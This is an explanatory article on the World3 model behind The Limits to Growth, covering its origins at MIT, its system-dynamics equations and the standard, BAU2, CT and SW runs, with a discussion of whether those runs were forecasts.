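# The World3 model and its long-run forecasts, checked against later data

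## Who built World3 and what it was for

World3 is a computer model of the world's population, economy and environment. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) under Dennis Meadows built it between 1970 and 1972 for the Club of Rome, a private group of scientists, industrialists and officials. The team reported the results in *The Limits to Growth* (1972). The model traces population, food, industrial output, non-renewable resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100. In the run that assumes the habits of 1900 to 1970 continue, growth ends in a steep fall during the twenty-first century.

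The book came out more than fifty years ago, so researchers can now compare a good part of its forecast with later data. But most of the years they can check are years of growth in the model too. Even if population and industry have grown much as they do in World3, it would still be uncertain whether they will decline as the model forecasts.

### From the Club of Rome to MIT

The Club of Rome grew out of a meeting that Aurelio Peccei, an Italian industrial manager, called in Rome in April 1968. Its members believed that poverty, pollution, unemployment and urban sprawl were parts of one connected problem, which they called the "problematique", and that experts who worked on the parts separately would fail. The Club lacked a method, and in 1970 the planner Hasan Özbekhan wrote it a prospectus. According to the website Laetus in Praesens, the Club passed it over and chose a project at MIT instead.

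That project began with Jay Forrester, an engineer who had built one of the first large digital computers and then moved to MIT's management school, where he developed system dynamics, a way of simulating a company or a city on a computer. In the summer of 1970 he went to a Club meeting in Bern and offered to try simulating the world the same way. According to American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012), he sketched the first version on the flight home and had a working prototype, World2, a few weeks later. Club members came to MIT for two weeks that July to look at it. In an interview, InfiniteMIT's *Jay Forrester SM ’45 (Part 2)*, Forrester recalled that his group had three or four weeks to prepare and filled some 80 pages with text and computer runs.

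Forrester (1971) described the World2 model in *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems*. It tracks five things: population, capital investment, natural resources, pollution, and the share of capital that goes to farming. He started the model in 1900 and adjusted it until its curves matched the conditions of 1970. In the basic run, resources dwindled, investment fell, and population peaked around 2020 and then slowly declined. He then cut resource use after 1970 by 75 per cent. In that run, industry kept growing, pollution built up, and population fell to a sixth of its peak within twenty years.

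Forrester did not build World3, though writers often credit him with it as well. Even the Club's *History of the Club of Rome*, by Mbewe, Wambua and Yusuf (2026), has the team working "under Forrester's supervision". But Forrester said in January 1971, while the work was going on, that Dennis Meadows was guiding the project and that its job was to re-examine, alter and extend the preliminary model. Jørgen Randers, who joined the team as a doctoral student, also says Meadows led it, in an interview published by the Club of Rome as *Jorgen Randers* (2025). By his account, Forrester already had his prototype and was busy writing it up, so he handed the Club's project to Meadows, who had finished his doctorate only the year before. The System Dynamics Society's *Jay W. Forrester and the History of System Dynamics* says instead that Forrester wanted to continue his work on cities. Both reasons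 could be true, and in either case Meadows ran the project. The book lists seventeen people from six countries as the project team. Forrester is not among them, but a footnote credits him with the prototype.

The Volkswagen Foundation funded the project. Eduard Pestel, a German engineer in the Club of Rome, secured $200,000 from it in July 1970, according to Mbewe and colleagues.

World3 draws heavily on World2, including its method and choice of subjects. The System Dynamics Society describes World3 as more elaborate but with the same basic patterns of behaviour. Both models produce a collapse, but because they share a designer's method and most of his assumptions, their agreement adds little to the case that the world will collapse.

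Forrester's book *World Dynamics* came out first, in June 1971, with about 40 pages of equations in the middle. *The Limits to Growth* followed in March 1972 with no equations. It has four authors, Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Randers and William Behrens, though Randers says Donella Meadows wrote the text alone, after an earlier report had been poorly received at the Club's annual meeting in Canada in 1971. The full technical report, *Dynamics of Growth in a Finite World*, contains the program itself but did not appear until 1974, so most readers could not check the equations for two years.

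A revised version of the book, *Beyond the Limits*, came out in 1992. *Limits to Growth: The 30-Year Update* followed in 2004, with a version of the model that later researchers call World3-03.

### Stocks, flows and feedback

System dynamics distinguishes stocks from flows, a distinction Forrester thought a kindergartner could grasp. A stock is a quantity that accumulates, such as the water in a bathtub or the people in a room. A flow is the rate at which something enters or leaves a stock. A company's balance sheet lists its stocks, and its profit and loss statement lists its flows. In World3, population is a stock that births increase and deaths reduce. Industrial capital (factories and machines) is another, which investment increases and wear reduces.

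Flows often depend on the stocks they change, which is called feedback. Reinforcing feedback, which Meadows and colleagues call a positive loop, produces exponential growth. For example, $100 in a bank at 7 per cent interest grows to $107 in the first year and $114.49 in the second, because each year's interest earns interest in turn. The doubling time is roughly 70 divided by the growth rate in per cent, so money at 7 per cent doubles in about ten years. Balancing feedback, which they call a negative loop, counteracts change, as a thermostat does. Deaths also work this way. If 5 per cent of a population of 10,000 die each year and nobody is born, 500 die in the first year but only 475 in the second, because fewer people are left to die.

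Balancing feedback would keep a system near its limit if it acted at once, but it usually acts late. Forrester encountered this problem in the 1950s at General Electric, whose appliance plants in Kentucky hired and laid off workers in a three-year cycle that managers could not explain. He worked through the company's hiring rules by hand and found that they were enough to cause the swings, even without the business cycle. According to American Scientist, his explanation was that the managers responded too late or too vigorously to changes in sales and inventory.

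The last ingredient is the table function. Many relationships do not follow a straight line. More food, for example, adds years to life in a hungry population but almost none in a well-fed one. A modeller can enter such a relationship as a short list of points on a curve, and the computer fills in the values between them. One curve in World2 doubles the death rate when pollution reaches 20 times its 1970 level and raises it tenfold at 60 times. Nobody had measured this effect, because pollution had never reached those levels. Much of the later argument about World3 concerns curves of this kind.

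To run the model, the computer moves forward in small steps of time. At each step it updates every stock by the same rule:

new stock = old stock + length of step × (inflow − outflow)

World3 then calculates the new flows from the new stocks and repeats the process. It has about 150 equations, but only 12 are for stocks and 21 for flows. According to American Scientist, most of the complexity is in the rest, which carry influences from one part of the model to another.

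A herd of deer shows how delayed feedback can push a population far above its limit. Suppose 500 deer live on an island with pasture for 1,000. Births add 30 per cent to the herd each year and deaths remove 10 per cent, so after one year there are 500 + 150 − 50 = 600 deer. Once the herd is larger than the pasture can feed, hunger raises deaths to 50 per cent a year and the herd shrinks by 20 per cent a year. If hunger acts at once, the herd fluctuates around 1,000 and never gets above 1,200. If it acts three years late, so that each year's deaths depend on how crowded the island was three years earlier, the herd passes the limit in year 4, keeps growing for three more years and reaches 1,792 before it drops to 470.

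| Year | Hunger acts at once | Hunger acts three years late | Three years late, and crowding ruins pasture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 4 | 1,037 | 1,037 | 1,037 |
| 7 | 1,194 | 1,792 | 1,792 |
| 11 | 1,101 | 734 | 734 |
| 13 | 1,057 | 470 | 470 |
| 15 | 1,014 | 676 | 301 |

In the last column, each year of overcrowding also permanently destroys enough pasture to feed 50 deer. The herd now falls to 301, and by then the island can feed only 600. This is the simplest form of overshoot and collapse. Growth and a late response produce the peak without any storm or disease, and the loss of pasture deepens the fall.

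The size of the overshoot depends on the growth rate and the length of the delay. Three years of growth at 20 per cent multiply the herd by 1.73, from 1,037 to 1,792. World population was growing by 2.1 per cent a year in 1970. At that rate, the number of people would double during a delay of about 33 years after passing a limit.

### What the team wanted to find out

The example has three endings because the rules differ, and Meadows and colleagues wanted to know which kind the world was heading for. A growing population can level off smoothly below its limit, overshoot and swing back, perhaps several times, or overshoot and lower the limit as it goes, as deer do when they strip their range. Meadows and colleagues call these "behavior modes" and say that the curves are not exact predictions for any particular year. They compare the task to throwing a ball in the air. Anyone can predict that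 the ball will rise, slow down and fall, but predicting how high it will go and where it will land takes a much more detailed calculation.

The team kept World3 coarse. It has one population for the whole planet, with no countries, trade or politics. All minerals and fuels form a single stock, and all long-lived pollutants form another. The team used world statistics where they existed and local data where they did not, and admitted that knowledge of the relationships ranged from "complete ignorance to extreme accuracy". It did not fit the model statistically to past data, although an economist would have. Forrester had rejected that approach on principle. He saw a model of this kind as a description of how the parts of a system affect one another, only as good as the expertise behind it.

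The book nevertheless firmly concludes that if the growth of population, industry, pollution, food production and resource use continues unchanged, the world will reach its limits within a hundred years, and the most probable result is a "rather sudden and uncontrollable decline in both population and industrial capacity". It also concludes that people can still choose a lasting, stable state that meets everyone's basic needs, and that the sooner they start, the better their chances.

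The first of these is hard to reconcile with the modesty about prediction. American Scientist objects that The Limits to Growth disclaims forecasts but then makes blunt statements about the future and offers them as a guide to policy. The objection seems fair, since a collapse within a century is a forecast even if the year is vague. But the disclaimer does limit what a test can show. A peak that comes ten years late would not refute the book, but a smooth levelling off without any policy to cause it would count heavily against it.

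The public took notice well before anyone could run such a test. *World Dynamics* had already reached the front page of the London *Observer* and been the subject of a full-length article in *Playboy*. This surprised Forrester, who had expected perhaps a hundred readers. He reckoned that interest in *The Limits to Growth* was ten times greater. That book's first reception, in Washington, was mostly hostile, and Randers thinks the hostility made it famous. It sold hundreds of thousands of copies in the Netherlands within weeks and was translated into 36 languages. The total number of copies seems to be unknown. Dartmouth Library gives more than 10 million and a figure of 30 million circulates widely, but Randers told the Club of Rome that he and Dennis Meadows believe it was three to four million.

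## How the model produces growth and collapse

In the deer example, a herd grew until it ruined its pasture. People and industrial capital are the two stocks in World3 that grow by themselves in this way. Both depend on farmland, minerals and fuels, and the environment's capacity to absorb waste, all of which their growth uses up or damages.

The model has twelve stocks in five sectors. *The World3 model revisited in Python*, the guide to a modern version of the program called PyWorld3, gives the number as 29 because it also counts delays. The other 17 store lagging quantities, such as the income that families have got used to, rather than anything physical. The equations below come from the 1974 technical report, as listed by WorldDynamics, another modern version. Most of the constants and starting values come from Wolfram's *Scenario_1*, which documents a software copy of World3-03, so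 a few may differ from the 1974 values.

| Sector | Stocks in 1900 | What it depends on in other sectors |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 650 million people aged 0–14, 700 million aged 15–44, 190 million aged 45–64, 60 million aged 65 and over | Food, services, industrial output per head, pollution |
| Capital | $210 billion industrial, $144 billion in services | Workers, cost of extracting resources, demand for food |
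| Agriculture | 0.9 billion hectares farmed, 2.3 billion more that could be, 8 million built on, natural fertility of 600 kg per hectare | Investment from industry, pollution, population |
| Non-renewable resources | 1 trillion units | Population, industrial output per head |
| Persistent pollution | 25 million units, 18 per cent of the 1970 level | Resource use, farm inputs |

### People

Babies enter the youngest age group, survivors move up, and every group loses some members to death each year. The number of births is

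births per year = children per woman × women aged 15 to 44 / 30

where the 30 spreads each woman's children over 30 fertile years. This is the reinforcing loop: more women have more babies, and about half of those babies grow up to be women. Deaths are the balancing loop, and they depend on life expectancy:

life expectancy = 28 years × food × health services × crowding × pollution

The last four terms are multipliers from table functions. People with just enough food, 230 kg of grain equivalent a year, and no medicine can expect to live 28 years. Twice as much food multiplies this life expectancy by 1.2, and five times as much multiplies it by 1.4. The best health services double it, so the maximum is about 78 years before any effect of crowding or pollution. The formula also creates another balancing loop, because a larger population has less food per person, and less food shortens lives.

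Fertility depends mainly on how many children people want. The 2004 version starts from 3.8 children and multiplies this by a social norm, which falls from 1.25 in a society without industry to 0.75 at an industrial output of $800 per head. It also multiplies by 0.7 if incomes are steady, so people at $800 with steady incomes want 2.0 children. To allow for children who may die, parents want 40 per cent more births if they believe life expectancy is 30 than if they believe it is 80. The norm lags behind changes in industrial output by about 20 years, and the belief lags behind actual life expectancy by about the same time.

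Meadows and colleagues based the link between income and family size on comparisons between countries. Birth rates fall as income per head rises, and surveys in seventeen countries showed that fewer people in the richer ones wanted four or more children. They explained this with the economist J. J. Spengler's view that families weigh the value of another child against its cost, and did not claim that income causes the pattern directly. Industrial society raises the cost, through schooling and the mother's lost earnings, and lowers the value, because children no longer work on the farm or support their parents in old age.

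If industry grew for long enough, births would fall close to replacement level and population could level off without a rise in deaths. But world industrial output in 1970 averaged about $230 per head, so industry would have to grow for decades first, and families would take about another 20 years to adjust.

### Capital

Industrial capital makes goods, and some of those goods are new capital. World3 calculates output as

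industrial output = industrial capital × (1 − f) / k

where f is the share of capital tied up in extracting resources and k is the capital-output ratio, the dollars of capital needed to make one dollar of output a year. Wolfram's *Industrial_Investment*, which cites the pages of the 1974 report for each part of this sector, gives k as 3 and the average life of capital as 14 years. With the 1900 stock and f at 5 per cent, output is $210 billion × 0.95 / 3, or $66.5 billion, which is about $42 per person.

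Consumption takes 43 per cent of output. Agriculture and services each take 10 per cent when people have as much food and as many services as they expect for their income, and each share rises when its own supply falls short. The rest, 37 per cent when there is no shortfall, is reinvested in industry. Because industry gets only what is left, a food shortage reduces investment in factories even if nobody has decided to invest less.

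Service capital (schools, hospitals, houses and banks) works in much the same way. It lasts 20 years, and each dollar of it produces a dollar of services a year. Those services include health care and family planning.

Labour has little effect on industrial output in the model. The labour force is 75 per cent of people aged 15 to 64, and it limits output only when there are more jobs than workers, which leaves some capital idle. Otherwise, extra people reduce industrial output per person without raising the total.

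### Food and land

Food production is the product of land and yield:

food = farmed land × yield per hectare × 0.7 × 0.9

yield = soil fertility × effect of farm inputs × effect of air pollution

Farmers harvest 70 per cent of the land in any year and lose a tenth of the crop in processing. With the 1900 values, the equations give about 270 kg per person, a little above the subsistence level of 230.

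In one of the model's balancing loops, a food shortage draws more investment into farming. The money goes to new land or to inputs such as fertiliser and machinery, whichever gives more food per dollar. Both yield less food per extra dollar as farming expands. Clearing a hectare costs $300 when 70 per cent of the potential farmland is still unused, $1,500 at 50 per cent and $7,400 at 10 per cent. The first $40 of inputs per hectare triples the yield, but increasing spending from $960 to $1,000 raises it by only 2 per cent.

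Intensive farming also wears out the land. A field farmed at five times its natural yield lasts only about a twentieth as long as one farmed at the natural level. Cities and factories take up more farmland as population and income rise. Upkeep can restore lost fertility, but hungry people spend less on upkeep, so a food shortage can make the next harvest worse.

Farming in World3 relies heavily on inputs from industry, which last only two years on average, compared with 14 for a factory. A fall in industrial output therefore affects farming quickly. If inputs drop from $200 to $100 per hectare, yields fall by about a quarter.

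### Minerals and fuels

The resource sector has a single stock, which never refills. Turner (2008), in *A comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 years of reality*, quotes the team's definition: a mineral or fossil fuel that industry needs and that takes far longer than the model's 200 years to form. The stock shrinks each year by

resource use = population × use per person

One resource unit is roughly what an average person used in 1970. Use per person rises steeply with industrial output per head and then flattens: 0.85 units at $200, 2.6 at $400, 5.4 at $800 and 7.0 at $1,400 and above. Meadows and colleagues based this curve on steel consumption in different countries in 1968 and on the history of steel and copper use in the United States, where the average person used about seven times the world average.

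The model's starting stock of nonrenewable resources would last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. If everyone alive in 1970 had used as much per person as Americans did, it would have lasted 36 years. Growth in use also shortens the time. If use grows at a rate g, a supply that would last R years at the present rate lasts ln(1 + g × R) / g years, so at 4 per cent growth a 250-year supply lasts about 60 years.

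Industry slows down long before the stock is empty, because miners take the rich and accessible ores first, then have to dig deeper and process more rock for each tonne of metal. A table function gives f, the share of industrial capital used for extraction, for each fraction of the stock remaining. The first two columns below give the whole table function from the 1974 report. The third follows from it with k = 3, and the fourth uses the growth formula below.

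| Resources left (% of 1900 stock) | Capital used for extraction (f) | Yearly output from $100 of capital | Growth of capital per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 60 | 5% | $31.70 | +3.9% |
| 50 | 10% | $30.00 | +3.4% |
| 40 | 20% | $26.70 | +2.2% |
| 30 | 50% | $16.70 | −1.3% |
| 20 | 70% | $10.00 | −3.6% |
| 10 | 90% | $3.30 | −6.0% |
| 0 | 100% | $0 | −7.1% |

The growth rate of capital is investment minus wear, divided by the stock of capital. If s is the share of output that goes back into industry and L is the life of capital in years, then

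net growth = (1 − f) × s / k − 1/L

While resources are plentiful, f is 0.05. With s = 0.35 (close to the 37 per cent calculated above), k = 3 and L = 14, investment adds 0.95 × 0.35 / 3, or 11.1 per cent, to the capital stock each year. Wear removes 7.1 per cent, so capital grows by about 4 per cent a year. This is a plausible rate for the twentieth century. The constants put industrial output at $790 billion in 1970, up from $66.5 billion in 1900, which is growth of 3.6 per cent a year.

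Wear removes the same 7.1 per cent of capital a year whatever happens to resources, but investment shrinks as f rises. The two are equal when f is about 0.39, which the table function gives when about 34 per cent of the resources are left. At higher values of f, capital wears out faster than industry can replace it. At f = 0.5, the stock shrinks by 1.3 per cent a year.

Output falls faster than capital does. As the remaining resources fall from 40 to 30 per cent of the initial stock, the output from each $100 of capital drops by more than a third, from $26.70 to $16.70. Six billion people with industrial output of $400 per head would use 15.6 billion units of resources a year and use up that tenth of the stock in a little over six years. Resource use slows as people become poorer, so the fall takes longer in the model, but the example shows how a century of steady growth can reverse so abruptly.

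The collapse in the standard run depends heavily on the steep part of this table function. According to Turner, the team based the function on data about resources that were becoming scarcer, such as the cost of oil exploration in the United States, and kept the first part flat to allow for better technology in finding and extracting resources. Extraction takes the same 5 per cent of capital until 40 per cent of the stock has gone, so good agreement between the model and the world before then is no evidence that the steep part is right.

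### Persistent pollution

Pollution in World3 means long-lived substances that spread around the world, such as lead, mercury, asbestos, stable pesticides and radioactive isotopes. It comes from resource use and farm inputs. The factors listed in Wolfram's *Pollution_Dynamics* combine to give one unit of pollution for every 50 units of resources used or every $1,000 of farm inputs. Resource use therefore adds to the pollution stock as it depletes the resource stock.

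The pollution takes about 20 years to reach the places where it does harm. Meadows and colleagues explain this delay with a separate simulation of the insecticide DDT, which evaporates, falls into the sea and passes through plankton into fish. In their run, the world begins to cut its use of DDT in 1970 and stops completely in 2000. The amount in fish still rises for 11 years after the cuts begin, and does not return to its 1970 level until 1995. If people wait for visible harm before acting, the harm will therefore get worse before it eases. At a growth rate of 4 per cent a year, emissions will have more than doubled by the time the effects of today's emissions appear.

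The environment breaks pollution down, but the process slows as pollution accumulates:

pollution absorbed per year = pollution / (1.4 × half-life)

The half-life, the time in which half of the pollution breaks down, is 1.5 years at the 1970 level. It rises by 4 per cent of that value each time pollution grows by an amount equal to the 1970 level. Absorption therefore cannot exceed about 25 times the 1970 rate. Even well below that limit, each equal increase in emissions raises pollution by more than the one before. The next table shows this by giving the level at which pollution would settle if the flow into the environment stayed constant.

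| Pollution arriving per year (multiple of what nature absorbed in 1970) | Level at which pollution settles (1970 = 1) | Effect on life expectancy | Soil fertility left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none | 93% |
| 5 | 6 | −1% | 68% |
| 10 | 16 | −2% | 36% |
| 15 | 36 | −8% | 20% |
| 20 | 96 | −72% | 20% |

The last column uses a soil recovery time of eight years, the model's value when people have just enough to eat. Better-fed people spend more on upkeep, and their soil recovers faster. The table function for soil damage ends at 30 times the 1970 level, so the last two rows are the same.

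In World3, pollution usually causes hunger before it poisons people. At 16 times the 1970 level, it barely shortens lives directly but removes almost two-thirds of the soil's fertility.

The evidence for these curves is much weaker than the evidence for resource use. Meadows and colleagues admit that there were hardly any global data on pollution and length of life. They tried several curves, found that the model's general behaviour stayed the same, and kept one they considered cautious. They argue that leaving the effect out would have been a bigger mistake than guessing its size. That is a reasonable argument for including some effect, since the effect of severe pollution is surely not zero. But the curve extends to 100 times the 1970 pollution level, where it shortens lives by 80 per cent, and nobody had observed global pollution at that level.

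### From falling resources to falling population

In the standard run, all the variables grow together for most of the twentieth century. Capital produces more goods, which help provide food and health care, so people live longer. Births fall more slowly than deaths, so population growth speeds up. In 1970 about 95 per cent of the resources are still in the ground. Resource use then rises quickly because there are more people and each uses more.

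Once less than 60 per cent of the nonrenewable resource stock is left, extraction begins to take capital away from manufacturing. The effect is hard to notice at first, since capital still grows by more than 3 per cent a year when half the stock is left. Then the table function that sets extraction's share of capital steepens, and the same number of factories produces less. Capital starts to shrink some time after output peaks, when investment no longer covers depreciation.

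Competition for the remaining output makes the decline worse. Suppose that 40 per cent of the resources are left, so f is 0.2, and 37 per cent of output goes back into industry. Capital then grows by 2.7 per cent a year. If food falls to half of what people expect, agriculture's share of output rises from 10 to 20 per cent and only 27 per cent is left for industry. Growth stops, even though f is still 0.2. Diverting output to protect the food supply therefore weakens the industry that provides agriculture with fertiliser and machinery in later years.

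Services and food production decline after industry does. Hospitals and schools are not replaced as they wear out, and farms lose their inputs within a few years. Population keeps growing for a while because the large generation born during the boom is still having children, and changes in health care affect life expectancy only after about 20 years. Meadows and colleagues regard this as the most serious stage because a growing population has less to share each year.

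The death rate eventually rises as food and health services decline. When people have twice the subsistence amount of food and health services worth $60 each, their life expectancy is 28 × 1.2 × 1.8, or about 60 years. If food falls to the subsistence level and health services to $20, it drops to 28 × 1.0 × 1.4, or about 39 years. Poverty also raises the desired family size again after a delay, so births do not fall in step with the food supply, and rising deaths have to bring the population down. Pollution peaks after industry does because emissions take 20 years to have their effect, and it lowers soil fertility when farmers have little money for upkeep.

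This is the same pattern as in the last column of the deer table, with the resource stock in place of the pasture. The resource loop is in one sense a balancing loop, since higher extraction costs slow industry, which reduces resource use. But lower use only slows the depletion, so the loop cannot return the system to its earlier state.

### Why doubling the resources does not prevent collapse

The Earth may hold more resources than the team assumed in the standard run, so Meadows and colleagues doubled the 1900 resource stock and left everything else unchanged. Later authors call a run of this kind BAU2. Industry grows larger than in the standard run, but then pollution rises so far that food production falls and the death rate jumps.

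One reason is that doubling a stock adds little time when its use is growing. By the formula above, a stock that would last 250 years at constant use lasts 60 years if use grows by 4 per cent a year. Doubling the stock extends that to only 76 years.

Those 16 years make a great difference to pollution because emissions rise with resource use. At 4 per cent growth a year, emissions nearly double in that time, increasing by a factor of 1.9. The pollution table shows that a doubling from 5 to 10 times the 1970 flow raises the eventual level from 6 to 16, while a further doubling to 20 times raises it to 96. In the standard run, scarce resources slow industry before emissions get far into that range. With twice the resources, industry keeps growing into it, and the effects appear only about 20 years later. By then, even closing every factory would not stop pollution from rising for some time,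 because the damaging emissions have already been released.

Land fertility falls first, which lowers crop yields, and more of industry's output goes to agriculture to make up the loss. That leaves less for investment, so industry declines even though resources are still fairly cheap to extract. The larger stock of resources runs short later and is severely depleted by the end of the run.

The revised book of 2004 has its own version of this run, with an extra change that favours industry. According to Wolfram, this version doubles the resource stock and also replaces the extraction table from 2002 onwards, so that extraction takes only 5 per cent of capital until 20 per cent of the resources are left. In *A Synopsis*, Meadows, Randers and Meadows report that industry grows for about 20 years longer than under business as usual, and then pollution again lowers yields and requires huge investment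 in agriculture.

Both versions follow from the assumption that pollution per unit of resources stays the same. If emissions per unit fell quickly enough, extra resources would not have to lead to a pollution crisis. BAU2 therefore shows only that more resources alone do not prevent collapse in the model.

### What the model leaves out

Because World3 has only one population, every person has the average income, diet and number of children. The data behind the model's curves differ between rich and poor regions, but the model cannot show one region starving while another has plenty, or people moving between them. A real food crisis might well begin in the poorest places while the world's average food supply still looked adequate.

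World3 also has no variable for prices, although Meadows and colleagues mention rising resource prices when they describe the standard run. The extraction table partly substitutes for prices by increasing the capital needed to extract resources as they become scarce. Meadows and colleagues say in the synopsis of the 2004 update that the model assumes markets that move investment between competing needs almost without delay. Economists have disputed whether this is enough, since prices can also lead people to use less of a material or look for another.

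The single resource stock hides the fact that copper, coal and oil run down at different speeds and have different substitutes. Turner points out that how to interpret the stock depends on how easily industry can switch between materials. The scarcest essential material sets the limit if industry cannot switch at all, but if it can switch freely, the limit depends on the sum of all materials and is much further away. The real situation is presumably somewhere in between, and probably differs for fuels and metals.

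World3 has no general variable for technology either. Some improvement is already built into the curves, such as higher yields from farm inputs and the flat start of the extraction table. To add more, the modeller has to decide which number to change, by how much and from what year. In the standard run, resource scarcity does not speed up invention.

World3 also leaves out war, armies, corruption, epidemics and natural disasters. Meadows and colleagues argue that this probably makes the model highly optimistic, because wars kill people and destroy capital, and armies use up money that could go into production. They are surely right about these omissions, but the model also leaves out separate minerals, prices and a faster search for substitutes, all of which could delay a shortage. We therefore can't tell from the omissions alone whether the model's collapse comes too early or too late.

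## What the 1972 runs said would happen, and when

The 1972 book contains a dozen runs of World3. Later researchers have mostly used four of them: the standard run, BAU2, the comprehensive technology run (CT) and the stabilized world run (SW). The standard run and BAU2 assume the world carries on as it did before 1970. CT and SW assume a drastic change of course in 1975 that did not happen.

| Run | Assumptions | Turning points |
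|---|---|---|
| Standard run | Relationships of 1900 to 1970 continue; resources would last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use | Industrial output per head falls from about 2015, the death rate rises from about 2020, population falls from about 2030 |
| BAU2 | The same, with twice the resources | Industrial output per head falls from about 2030 to 2035 (estimate), population later |
| CT | Twice the resources; from 1975, a quarter of the resource use and pollution per unit of output, doubled crop yields, and perfect birth control for all who want it | Collapse in the later part of the century |
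| SW | From 1975, the same cuts in resource use and pollution, perfect birth control, a desired family of two children, industrial output per head held near its 1975 level, and more spending on food, soil and services | No collapse before 2100 |

The dates for the standard run come from Turner's *Is Global Collapse Imminent?* (2014), in which population falls by about half a billion people per decade after its peak. Meadows and colleagues give no dates for BAU2 in their text, so the table's estimate starts from 2015 and adds either the 16 extra years that a doubled resource stock allows or the 20 or so extra years in the 2004 version of the run.

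According to Turner, the death rate starts to rise by the early 2020s in the standard, CT and SW runs, though more steeply in the standard run and CT. A rising death rate is therefore weak evidence of collapse unless industrial output per head and food per head are also falling.

### The other runs

Meadows and colleagues reached CT by removing one limit at a time. When they doubled the resources and cut their use per unit of output to a quarter, pollution ended growth. When they also cut pollution per unit of output to a quarter, population and industry grew well beyond their earlier peaks, and then farmland ran out. Doubling crop yields as well brought industrial output per head close to the American level of 1970, but only briefly, because industry had grown fourfold and cancelled out the pollution controls. Perfect birth control in place of higher yields only delayed the food crisis,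 by about 20 years. CT combined all these measures, and soil erosion, depleted resources and pollution ended growth at about the same time.

In the book, the team only doubled CT's resource stock and slowed its use, and a prosperous population still uses up most of it. This does not match Turner's description of the resources as effectively unlimited.

The remaining runs added deliberate limits. Holding population constant from 1975 did not prevent a resource crisis, because industry kept growing. Holding industrial capital constant as well, from 1985, prevented a sharp collapse, but resource shortages eventually reduced output. Only limits combined with technology produced a stable state that lasted until 2100. In the strictest version, with births set equal to deaths from 1975, world population stayed slightly above its 1970 level, people lived nearly 70 years on average, and income was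 about $1,800 per head, half the American average at the time. SW was a milder version in which families merely wanted two children, so population grew much more before levelling off.

The team also tried starting the SW policies in 2000 instead of 1975. Population and industry reached much higher levels, pollution was worse, and the world severely depleted its resources. During the 25 years of delay, the world used about as many resources as it does in SW from 1975 to 2100. SW is therefore no longer a possible future, since even a world that adopted all its policies today would start from a very different position.

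### Values for 2000 and 2020

Turner measured how far the standard, CT and SW runs were from observed data in 2000. The next table gives each run's values for that year, calculated from those differences and a world population of 6.1 billion. It shows output, food and services relative to the standard run.

| In 2000 | Standard run | BAU2 | CT | SW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 6.1 billion | 6.1 billion | 6.1 billion | 4.6 billion |
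| Industrial output per head (standard run = 100) | 100 | 100 | 130 | 105 |
| Food per head (standard run = 100) | 100 | 100 | 210 | 130 |
| Services per head (standard run = 100) | 100 | 100 | 140 | 150 |
| Persistent pollution (1970 = 1) | 3.1 | 3.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Resources left (% of the run's own 1900 stock) | about 70 | about 85 | over 90 | about 85 |

The BAU2 column follows from how World3 treats resources, which affect the rest of the model only through the share of capital used to extract them. That share does not rise until 40 per cent of the stock has gone. Neither the standard run nor BAU2 has reached that point in 2000, so they differ then only in the fraction of resources left. At the standard run's rate of depletion, the two begin to separate around 2010. Data on population, food or industry from before then cannot show which run the world is following, although industry turns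 down in about 2015 in the standard run and perhaps 15 to 20 years later in BAU2.

The figures for 2020 are only rough. Turner also compared how fast each curve was rising in 2000, when the world was adding about 80 million people a year. In the standard run the increase was a quarter larger, or 100 million. If that increase then shrank evenly to zero by 2030, population would be about 7.4 billion in 2020. Similar arithmetic gives roughly 7.5 to 8 billion for BAU2, 7 to 8 billion for CT, and a little under 5 billion for SW. In 2020, industrial output per head is already falling in the standard run. Industry is still growing in BAU2 and CT, and has almost levelled off in SW.

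None of these figures is precise. Meadows and colleagues deliberately left the vertical scales off their graphs and made the time axis vague. But they drew every run to the same scale, so comparisons between runs are more reliable than absolute values. Turner gives differences in steps of 5 per cent, which is probably as precisely as anyone can read the curves.

The dates are harder to read, and reviewers have disagreed about them. Passell, Roberts and Ross (1972), three economists who reviewed the book for the New York Times, put the fall in income per head at around 2020 and the fall in population "a few decades later". Turner puts them at 2015 and 2030, but had earlier placed the collapse in the same run at about the middle of the century, presumably meaning the middle of the fall rather than its start. A reading error of five years for industry and ten or more for population seems realistic.

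### Were these forecasts?

Meadows and colleagues wrote that the graphs from the 1972 runs "are indications of the system's behavioral tendencies only" and that the exact timing of events in the standard run is "not meaningful". They argued that changing the numbers in the model might shift the date of a collapse but would not prevent it.

Later discussions often overlook that the team considered the model valid only up to the point in each graph where growth ends. Its assumptions about family size, spending and the distribution of income come from a long period of growth. The team was sure people would behave differently once incomes and population began to fall, but could not guess how, so it left such changes out. It therefore declined to defend the speed and depth of the steep fall after the peak, which is the best-known part of the standard run.

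Other passages in the book are much firmer. The team wrote that without a major change in the present system, growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". Growth followed by collapse was the only conclusion it considered justified under all the assumptions it had tested by then, including every technological one. The team could find no set of policies that avoids collapse unless society deliberately limits growth.

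Meadows and colleagues also say that they chose the most optimistic estimate in every doubtful case, so that growth lasts longer in the model than it probably can in reality. The dates therefore matter more than the disclaimer about timing suggests. If the real economy kept growing for decades after the peak in the standard run, imprecise timing alone would not explain the difference, because by the team's own account the model's peak should come later than the real one.

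The book's launch did not encourage readers to see the runs as loose illustrations. *Limits to Growth Revisited* (Hecox, 1976) describes the campaign. Some members of the Club of Rome were already warning political leaders about the results in the summer of 1971. Potomac Associates, the research group that published the book, hired a public relations firm, and newspapers carried the story widely at the end of February 1972. On 2 March the book was presented to 250 invited guests at the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, at a symposium that the Xerox Corporation paid for. The popular press concentrated on the predictions of collapse.

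In the commentary at the end of the book, the Club's executive committee writes that the project "was not intended as a piece of futurology". But it also calls the warnings "amply justified" and says the world must change direction significantly within the decade.

Critics objected that using a computer made the argument seem more authoritative than it was. Passell, Roberts and Ross compared the model to a Rube Goldberg device that takes in arbitrary assumptions and turns out arbitrary conclusions "that have the ring of science". Hecox reports a similar complaint, that the method reproduced what the modelers already believed. The charge of arbitrariness goes too far, since the team based some of its curves on data and admitted that it had guessed others. But the objection to the presentation is fair, because the firm conclusions reached the public two years before the equations did, through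 a publicity campaign that left little room for the caveats.

The runs are best treated as conditional forecasts. The standard run applies only if human values and the way the world economy works do not change greatly from the previous hundred years. A worldwide policy of two-child families would break this condition, but a gradual fall in births as incomes rise would not, because the model already includes it.

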